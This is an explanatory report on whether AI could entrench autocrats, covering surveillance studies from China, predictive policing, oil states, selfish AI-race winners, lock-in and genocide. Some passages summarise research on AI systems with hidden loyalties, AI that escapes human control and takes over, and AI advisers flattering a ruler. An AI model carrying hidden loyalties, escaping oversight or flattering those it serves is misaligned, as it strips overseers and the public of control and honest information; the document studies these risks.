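To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather. A thunderstorm today can affect whether a crowd gathers, but not whether the police bought AI last year. The researchers used a statistical program to find which combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere in China that day best predicted local unrest. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

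The table shows how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when conditions became one standard deviation more favourable to it.

| Technology | Rise in unrest with an average stock | Rise with a stock one standard deviation larger |
|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 |

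More police AI reduced the effect of these conditions by a quarter, and more AI and cameras together reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools made only a small difference (last row), which could be due to chance. That result makes it less likely that prefectures with more AI were calmer simply because they were richer or better run.

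The result is still uncertain. The weather is random, but the police chose where to buy AI, and a prefecture that bought a lot of it may have recruited more informants at the same time. Beraja and his co-authors checked several other explanations, including police hiring and local officials' hopes of promotion, but not the recruitment of informants. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true reduction from AI without extra cameras could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

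*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for a conference in August 2026, supports the same conclusion with different data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and matched them to 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. Cameras did reduce protests within about 200 metres in the most closely watched places, but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The comparison between cities is only a correlation, so it can't rule out informants as the explanation either.

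The police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Around half the extra products were for commercial customers, and Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered. A government that buys AI to prevent protest may therefore be able to buy better AI later. This could help an autocracy in an AI race, but the evidence covers only face recognition up to 2020, and police video is much less useful for training a language model.

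### More arrests and slower welfare spending

A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from people with ordinary complaints has to keep both groups quiet, usually by spending money on things everyone values, such as pensions and hospitals. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance reduces the need for this spending, because once the police can identify the likely organisers, it is cheaper to arrest them than to please everyone.

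Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005. Over the next two years, public security spending in counties in those prefectures rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more than elsewhere, depending on the method.

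The second stage added street cameras, which 660 counties and districts tried first. Xu counted their political prisoners with a database kept by a commission of the US Congress. On average, a pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties. The average county detained only 0.13 people a year, so the number nearly doubled, but this adds up to about 63 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. Many others probably went unrecorded. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

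Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in the places that finished the first stage early. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so the cost of policing does not fully explain it. Pilot counties in the second stage also had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than Xu's model predicts they would have had without the pilot. Education spending and the number of welfare centres did not clearly change.

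These results show how local governments used surveillance, but they don't show that it kept the peace. Most of the system consisted of databases and ordinary cameras, and face recognition came later. If Xu is right, even fairly simple technology can make life worse for people who never protest, because the government has less reason to keep them content.

### Evidence from other countries

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) examines 153 projects that Huawei carried out in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. It compares what happened in each country with a prediction of how that country would have developed without Huawei's equipment, based on countries that had none.

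In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each increased after Huawei equipment arrived, by 20 to 25 per cent of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. Arrests for online posts increased by about 10 per cent of that gap. In democracies any changes were tiny, perhaps because courts, legislatures and journalists limited what officials could do with the same equipment. The measures come from experts' ratings, and experts who saw Huawei arrive might have assumed that repression would follow. That is less likely because ratings did not worsen after other kinds of Chinese aid.

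Most of the money went on telecoms networks, so this is weak evidence about AI. It also doesn't show whether repression helped those governments stay in power. The usual evidence on survival comes from the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who calculated that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since then, as Democracy Digest reports. Digital tools spread over the same period, but military juntas, which tend to be short-lived, also became rarer. Much of the period came before face recognition was common, so AI can't explain most of the change.

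### Pei's case for informants

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks outsiders overestimate the role of technology in Chinese surveillance. In his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he used yearbooks from China's local governments to reconstruct how the police watch people. He concludes in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that the system relies mainly on labour and organisation.

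China has few secret police for its population. According to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents. East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 for a population about one-ninetieth the size. China needs so few because universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much of the watching. Minxin Pei estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people act as general informants, mostly unpaid, and the police recruit others for specialised work.

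China's two main watch lists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, just under 1 per cent of the population. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual meeting of the national legislature, local officials may assign five people to follow each important target. Doing this for everyone on the lists would take 36 to 64 million people, so officials have to choose whom to follow. Pei thinks the system could become overwhelmed if a slump drove another 1 per cent of the population to protest. He also gives surveillance only part of the credit for China's stability, because a growing economy meant there were fewer enemies to watch.

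Pei's sources may favour his conclusion, because local yearbooks report on people and meetings, while the technical details of surveillance are secret, as he acknowledges. He also disagrees with *AI-tocracy* less than it seems. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and Pei accepts that technology has greatly increased the party's ability to watch people.

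Research by the sociologist Han Zhang suggests that surveillance technology and human informants work together. China's cities divide neighbourhoods into small "grids" and employ grid workers to check on households and settle disputes. These workers often skip patrols, so some cities now track their phones and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Zhang used 51,611 government contracts to identify these cities. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) reports that protests fell significantly in them. This suggests that grid workers help prevent protests, so places with few informants might gain less from the technology.

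To decide between the two views, researchers would need places where one part of the system changed and the other did not, and China may soon provide some. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money. Face-recognition cameras need constant cleaning and software updates, so some cities will probably let them decay while keeping their informants. If protests increased in those cities compared with similar ones that maintained their cameras, that would support Beraja and colleagues, while an increase mainly where cities dismissed grid workers would support Pei. Countries that import the cameras offer another test, because Pei expects those without a party that reaches into every workplace to get much less control than China has.

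### Could AI replace the informants?

AI already seems to be replacing some police officers. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Informants are harder to replace because they hear what people say at home or at work, where there may be no camera. Anyone can also evade a street camera by wearing a mask, or phone tracking by leaving the phone at home.

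Language models could take over much of the listening, since they can go through every recorded call and message, which no network of informants could do. People who knew this might talk only face to face, with no phone nearby, and the government would again need an informant to hear them. But organising a large protest through such conversations is slow.

AI is much further from replacing the people who act on the information. Someone still has to knock on doors, talk a petitioner out of travelling or stand outside a flat for a week. AI could make each official more useful by helping a government choose the right 1,000 people to visit, but the five-person teams would still need five people until robots could do the work.

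### Tests of predictive policing

Predictive policing software scores places or people for the chance of future crime or unrest. No independent test of China's systems exists, but police forces in the United States have released enough data for researchers to check American systems.

In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, analysed 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each prediction was for a type of crime likely to occur at a particular place and time. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate below 0.5%. Sankin and Mattu counted only predictions for places the police did not go on to patrol, so deterrence does not explain the misses.

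Such a low rate doesn't quite prove that the software was useless, because crime is rare in any one small area during a single shift, and random guesses might have done even worse. A fairer test compares the software with the people it would replace. In trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, George Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that an earlier version of the same company's method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company, but both trials were randomised, unlike the Plainfield analysis. The software can probably direct patrols somewhat better than an analyst, at least in places with plenty of crime to learn from.

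Chicago's police tried to predict who would be involved in shootings, rather than where they would happen. In 2013 they listed 426 people they thought were at high risk. Jessica Saunders and two colleagues at RAND (2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police seem to have used the list to find suspects after a crime, though it was meant to prevent crimes. Chicago later gave risk scores to hundreds of thousands of people before abandoning the programme in 2019.

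A government that mainly wants to frighten people may not mind if its list is inaccurate.

### Self-censorship

Surveillance can also make people monitor their own behavior. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that constant monitoring in China leads people to follow everyday rules without direct threats. They expect this effect to fade as people get used to the cameras and learn that breaking a rule rarely has consequences.

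Jonathon Penney (2016) used traffic to Wikipedia to measure self-censorship, because people who censor themselves may not admit it when asked. After Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much of the internet the US government was monitoring, views of articles related to terrorism, such as the one on al-Qaeda, fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the comparison. Reading them was legal, and there was no sign that anyone had been in trouble for it. Readers in a country that does punish people for what they read online would have much more reason to stop.

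Frightening people makes it harder for a government to predict what they will do. Xu points out that visible repression teaches people to hide their opinions, which leaves the police with worse information. A government that wants to frighten people and still learn what they think can publicise a few arrests and hide the rest of its surveillance, though people who have seen the arrests will still be more careful.

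### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats killed at least ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Much of the city had been under Covid-19 restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. The next night, crowds marched in Urumqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world. Within days, people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities. Some held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign.

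China's surveillance was at its most intense that year, since people in many cities had to scan a health code on their phones to enter a shop or take a train. It still did not stop the protests. The watch lists cover about 1 per cent of the population, and most of the protesters had probably never been on one. There were also few organisers to arrest in advance, because the same news had angered people everywhere at once. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* warns of this kind of failure, in which a system misses real threats and gives a government a false sense of stability.

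Iran's cameras and informers also failed to prevent the protests of January 2026. The authorities ended the protests with killings and an internet shutdown, neither of which requires AI.

Surveillance was more useful to the Chinese police after the protests began, because it helped them trace people who had taken part. The protests soon stopped and have not returned on that scale. But the government also dropped most of its Covid-19 restrictions on 7 December, less than two weeks after the fire, so the protesters had largely got what they wanted.

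## Whether a winner would act selfishly

The fourth premise is that the winner would use its power selfishly or to destroy a group of people. Selfish use comes in degrees. A company could keep nearly all the profit from its AI, as most companies would like to, and spend some of it on politicians who will protect the rest. A president or chief executive could use AI to make sure nobody can ever remove them. At the extreme, a winner could impose their own values on people born centuries later.

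A company may be able to gain political influence without spending money. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical company, Apex AI, that supplies the government's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the advisers' economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

A winner with good intentions could do some of the same harm. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A Roman emperor who made slavery permanent might have believed he was protecting civilisation, but the slaves would still have suffered. Good intentions help most when the winner also lets other people overrule its decisions.

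### What rulers need from other people

Until now even selfish rulers have had to keep many people on their side. The philosopher David Hume was surprised by how easily the few govern the many. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he wrote that the governed always have more force, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of tyrants. A Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his guards to help him.

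AI could make states less dependent on people. States have always needed soldiers, police and officials, and have paid them with taxes on other people's work. In a 2026 essay that he says gives only his own views, Dean Ball, whose team at OpenAI studies the concentration of power, suggests that autonomous weapons could soon do the fighting, software could do much of the administration, and data centres could provide the money. People might then still vote but have very little power, because the government would no longer need anything from them.

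Ordinary people could lose their influence over the state without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they have this influence partly through votes and partly because the state depends on their work. If AI gradually takes over that work, they lose the influence it gave them, and their influence through votes becomes harder to defend.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the same reasoning to a deliberate seizure of power. It describes three risk factors: leaders could have AI workforces loyal only to them, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. All three require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. With such AI, a ruler could later replace even the allies who helped in the coup.

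In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Ghana as an example of the public resistance that rulers with advanced AI would no longer have to fear. Soldiers had taken over the country, but so many people were unhappy with how it was run that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. A country can't function if the people who run its ports and hospitals won't cooperate. If AI could have done those jobs, the soldiers might have stayed in power.

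The dependence argument shows that one restraint on rulers could disappear, but not that a ruler without it would be selfish. Rich countries look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote, and most younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

The restraint would also weaken unevenly. If robots did 95 per cent of a country's work but still needed human technicians to repair them, the technicians could stop that work by going on strike. Everyone else would depend on the technicians being willing to strike on their behalf.

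### The test of oil states

Oil gives a government an income that hardly depends on its citizens' work, so oil states are the closest existing test of the dependence argument. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy observed that a state with enough oil money could grow without taxing its people and use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* reports that later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

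Most research supports Mahdavy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, though the strength of the link varies by region. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that this analysis covered 246 estimates from 29 studies, and that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

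One objection is that the causation might run the other way, with dictatorships drilling more because they need the money. Ross answers that bad government discourages drilling, because companies don't want to invest where they might lose everything. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a more serious challenge in 2011, when they found no resource curse in data going back to 1800. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with significant oil income became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as those without it. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil income became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it.

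Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments began to receive more of the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. If they are right, AI would make a government less dependent on its citizens only if the government received much of the income from AI. If the company kept the money, the government would still need its taxpayers, though the company could do without them.

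Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general curse. They find it almost entirely among the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and say that even there it partly reflects which states survived. A tiny sheikhdom without oil might never have become a separate country, so it would be missing from the comparison. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, and Smith and Waldner suspect that oil sometimes helped. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, a large recent oil discovery has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics, though the money has had only a few years to do so.

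*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, by the same two researchers, says there is still no consensus on whether the curse exists, but there is substantial evidence that a lot of oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. This suggests that a dictatorship with its own income from AI would be harder to remove. A democracy might be less affected. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

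Rulers of oil-rich states also share some of their money, typically by keeping taxes low and spending heavily on supporters, so they are less selfish about wealth than about power. Some of this spending is presumably meant to prevent revolts, and a ruler who no longer feared revolts could stop it. Xu found that in China, spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly where the police had better tools for identifying troublemakers.

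AI could reduce rulers' dependence on their people much more than oil does, because an oil state still needs workers and soldiers, who can refuse to work or fight. Automated oil fields and robot armies would not refuse. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues, but his oil workers went on strike in 1978, and his government fell in February 1979 on the same day that his army declared itself neutral.

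### How far a little goodwill would go

A selfish winner might still make everyone rich. If world output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal all of today's output. A winner who cared about other people only slightly might give away that much, since the other 99 per cent would buy nearly anything the winner wanted.

Scott Alexander makes a light-hearted version of this argument in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), written for people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a permanent underclass. He points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. If Amodei ended up owning galaxies, everyone else would at worst own a moon in one of them.

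The amounts depend heavily on how much output grows. World output is now about $14,000 per person a year. The table shows what each person would receive every year if the winner divided a share of total output equally among today's population.

| Share given away | Output grows tenfold | Output grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | $360 | $3,600 |
| 1% | $1,400 | $14,000 |
| 10% | $14,000 | $140,000 |

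Only the last figure would make everyone rich by today's standards. Hundredfold growth would take about 156 years at 3 per cent a year, or about 12 years at the 45 per cent in Robin Hanson's model.

The lowest share in the table is what rich countries give now. The main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in foreign aid in 2025, or 0.26 per cent of their combined income, down from 0.34 per cent the year before, the largest annual fall on record (OECD, 2026). Only four countries gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent, and the most generous, Norway, gave 1.03 per cent, according to Hellenic Aid's *Preliminary Official Development Assistance (ODA) Levels in 2025*. The United States gave $29 billion, about 0.1 per cent of its income.

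These figures show that goodwill towards strangers is weak, but they don't refute the generosity argument. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. After hundredfold growth, today's overall rate of giving would give every person more than three times that amount. Even the American rate would give each person about $1,400. After only tenfold growth, the overall rate would give each person $360, but less than a third of the total would be enough to end extreme poverty if it went to the poorest.

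Very rich individuals give more, though not a great deal. According to a comment on *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, Forbes found that the 400 richest Americans of 2023 had given away more than $250 billion over their lifetimes, less than 6 per cent of their combined net worth. The commenter takes this as a sign that billionaires are about as selfish as everyone else. Many of them have promised to give away much more when they die, but a winner whom AI kept alive for centuries might never have to keep such a promise.

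People who live on a gift also cannot demand that it continue. Foreign aid fell by 23 per cent in real terms in one year, and the people who depended on it had no vote in the countries that cut it. *On Owning Galaxies* objects that the argument also assumes ordinary property rights would survive such a change. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* warns against assuming that people would get even a tiny share. Horses ended up in glue factories when their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. That warning is about AI that has escaped human control, though, and a human winner would probably care more about people than such an AI would.

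Some goods, such as the highest rank or the final say over a country's laws, can belong to only one person, however rich the world becomes. A winner could give everyone a mansion and still refuse to let them vote, so generosity with money is weak evidence that a winner would give up power.

The number of winners matters too. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that many people who each care a little about a shared goal may together do a lot for it. Suppose that each powerful person values a dollar spent on ending disease as much as one cent spent on themselves. Nobody would give a dollar alone. But if 1,000 of them agreed to give a dollar each, each would lose a dollar and gain something they valued at $10. With only 50 people, each would gain only 50 cents' worth, so they wouldn't agree. A single ruler has nobody to make such an agreement with, so they would have to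 care much more about ending disease to give the same amount.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. It bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki almost as soon as the weapons were ready, but it did not use its monopoly to rule the world. In 1946 it proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place.

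One reason for this restraint was that the United States was weaker than it looked. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading western Europe. Governing the Soviet Union after an attack would have taken an occupying force of millions, and most American soldiers wanted to go home. The winner of an AI race might be able to use robots and AI surveillance instead of soldiers.

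American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build a bomb. The leader of an AI race who knew that a rival was six months behind would have to decide quickly whether to use the lead, and might attack out of fear of what the rival would do later, even with no wish to rule the world.

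Moral scruples also played a part. After Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission, and he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. A winner with similar scruples might refuse to start a war but be much more willing to take control by disabling other countries' weapons or buying up their industries, because nobody would have to die.

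Truman also needed Congress to fund his policies, and he had to win the 1948 election. An elected leader who won an AI race would face the same limits unless AI had made Congress and the voters easy to ignore. A company's head would not face them, though the company would still have to obey the government.

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly in the late 1940s to dominate every other country, which shows that the holder of a decisive weapon will not always do so. But this is a single case, and the United States was a democracy that had just finished a long war. If Stalin had been the only leader with the bomb in 1945, he might have acted very differently.

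### Who would end up with the power

People who seize power are probably worse than average. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects them to have more of the dark triad traits: narcissism, ruthless manipulation of others and a lack of empathy. Even if few leaders are ruthless, those few could make up a large share of the people who seize power. As a made-up example, suppose one leader in 20 is ruthless, and ruthless leaders are ten times as likely as others to seize power when they get the chance. About a third of the people who seized power would then be ruthless.

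Good people have no obvious advantage to offset this. In an essay in *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with the right moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force.

The selection effect is weaker if the winner doesn't have to seize power. A chief executive might win because the company's engineers were better, and a president might already be in office when the country's AI pulled ahead. 80,000 Hours suggests that some winners might take power reluctantly, to stop others from racing ahead with unsafe AI. It doesn't find this very convincing, and a selfish winner would claim the same motive.

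Power may also change the person who gets it. Many rulers are cruel because they fear losing power. Davidson and 80,000 Hours both point out that someone who could never lose it would have no practical reason to censor newspapers or torture dissidents. But such a person would also have no practical reason to keep promises, so their treatment of other people would depend mostly on their character. Spite or fanaticism would then matter more than it does in rulers who have to be careful.

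### Making one person's values permanent

A dictator's death has usually given his successors a chance to abandon his policies. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years his successors were dismantling much of his economic system. AI could prevent this kind of change. A ruler could train AI systems to pursue certain goals and put them in charge of the army, the economy and the training of later systems. Software doesn't age, and each generation of AI could check that the next had the same goals.

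Other things that usually end regimes might also stop working. If machines did all the work, strikes would achieve nothing. Like Bostrom's bad singleton, a regime that ruled the whole world would have no neighbours to overtake it. People call this outcome *lock-in* because later generations could not undo it.

Fixing values in this way would be hard because a ruler's instructions would eventually have to cover situations nobody had imagined. A medieval king who ordered machines to defend the true faith would have left them no guidance on organ transplants. The machines would have to interpret his wishes, and their interpretations might drift over many generations. Today's methods for giving AI particular goals are also unreliable. A ruler would need much better ones to be confident that his values would last a century, let alone a thousand years.

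A ruler might also decide not to fix anything. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it unlikely that powerful people would agree about what is good, even after careful reflection. If they did agree and wanted to bring it about, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of turning out well. A dictator would also have few people around him willing to say he was wrong, and his AI advisers might flatter him.

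### A few people or misaligned AI

Davidson says, in a note he calls rough, that AI takeover would probably be less bad than human takeover. Some people would instead accept rule by a few humans if the alternative were rule by AI that had escaped human control.

His main reason is that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour. He finds current models kinder and more honest than most people, and thinks AI is less likely than humans to be vengeful or sadistic. He also expects an AI capable of taking over the world to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although a human who took good advice from AI could avoid them too.

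Davidson also gives several reasons for doubt. An AI that took over would have done something its developers tried hard to prevent, which suggests that its training had failed, perhaps in other ways too. Its values could be much stranger than any human's. Most people, even bad ones, like friendship, games and pleasure, so a human ruler would probably want some of these to continue. Future AI may do most of its training on tasks such as writing software, where it earns rewards for success and not for kindness. An AI that mainly wanted to finish tasks efficiently might fill the future with activity that no person would value.

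In an online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter said that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better. The commenter had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering, where the question was a common topic.

The case for preferring an AI ruler to a human one depends mostly on how today's chatbots behave, and they behave well partly because people can still correct them. An AI that had taken over would no longer have that reason, and neither would a human ruler. We have thousands of years of evidence about how people use power, and they have often used it badly. We have no such record for a superintelligence, so it is hard to be confident about which would rule better.

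## Genocidal use

The second half of the fourth premise is that the winner of an AI race might use its power to destroy a group of people. The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts that can amount to genocide: killing members of a group, causing them serious physical or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. These acts are genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

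A state can therefore commit genocide without killing anyone, and even the killing of millions may not legally count as genocide. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people in Cambodia in the 1970s, most of them from the Khmer majority. A UN-backed court later convicted surviving leaders of genocide only against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. For their treatment of other victims, it convicted them of crimes against humanity, which are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and do not require an intent to destroy a group. UN investigators accused Iran of crimes against humanity in September 2026 over its crackdown on protesters, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. A winner who killed all its political opponents might likewise not be legally guilty of genocide.

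Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use "omnicide" for the killing of all or nearly all humans. They sort their scenarios by whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody intended the killing. In their example about states, rival countries program their drones to strike back whenever someone crosses a line, and the counterattacks escalate until almost everyone is dead, although no leader wanted that outcome. Genocide is easier to imagine than omnicide as a deliberate policy, because the perpetrators expect their own group to survive and often to gain from it.

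### Proving intent

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. It was the first time the court had held a state responsible for committing genocide. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), Rohingya insurgents attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017, and the army began "clearance operations" the same day. The court thought the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

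Myanmar said it was fighting an insurgency. The judges of the International Court of Justice inferred its intent from its forces' actions and from the background, including long-standing discrimination, military-sponsored hate speech, attacks on children and the destruction of Rohingya villages. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), they kept the court's strict test, under which an intent to destroy the group must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but added that a state can have this intent and a military aim at the same time.

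EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) reports that the judges' main disagreement was also about proof of intent. The six dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

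The ruling also widened the meaning of "destroy". Earlier judgments required an intent to destroy a group physically or biologically, and both sides in the case had accepted this, according to The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal intent*. The court said that a group can cease to exist without its members dying, for instance if a state takes away its children. The act must still be one of the five listed in the Convention, so destroying a group's monuments is not enough. A winner with close control over a population might find slow methods, such as taking away children, easier to hide than mass killing.

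If an AI chose the victims, its instructions and records could be better evidence of intent than the behaviour of soldiers. But the winner would hold those records and could delete them. Myanmar also controlled much of the evidence against it and refused to cooperate with investigators, so the judges drew inferences more freely.

### The school in Minab

AI-assisted war can kill many civilians without anyone intending to destroy a group. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren.

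The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports what officials told Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon investigation. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. American forces were planning strikes with Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to combine intelligence from many sources. The published accounts do not show that AI independently chose the school.

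Speed seems to have made the old error harder to catch. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut some checks from hours of staff work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some staff relied on Maven to notice outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that try to reduce civilian deaths, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

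A mistaken attack can still be a crime. The UN investigators concluded that the United States had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, which they called reckless and a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* had already said in March that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that the Pentagon decided to withhold its own report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

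Recklessness about one building is very different from wanting to destroy the Iranian people. But a government that did want to destroy a group could blame its software for the deaths. To tell recklessness from intent, a court could ask whether the mistakes kept hitting the same group, and whether the government fixed the system once it knew about them.

### What has limited genocide

Genocide has usually needed many willing perpetrators, a way to identify the victims and freedom from outside intervention. Some perpetrators have also held back because they needed the victims' labour. Some argue that sufficiently advanced AI could weaken all of these limits at once for the winner of an AI race.

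In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists and the people they recruited killed at least 500,000 Tutsi in about 100 days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part, in a country of about seven million. A campaign that needs 200,000 people in a country that size has to recruit one person in 35. If machines cut the number to 200, one in 35,000 would be enough, and almost any country has that many people willing to take part.

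Reluctance to kill has restrained people less than one might hope. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse men who felt unable to take part in a massacre of Jews. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, though more dropped out during the day. In Myanmar, according to Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*, some Buddhist villagers joined soldiers in killing their Rohingya neighbours.

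Insiders who warn the victims may matter more than those who only refuse to take part. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, told Danish politicians when the round-up of Denmark's Jews would begin, and more than 7,000 of them escaped by boat to Sweden. If each insider has a one in 1,000 chance of giving such a warning, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent with 1,000 insiders, but about 5 per cent with 50.

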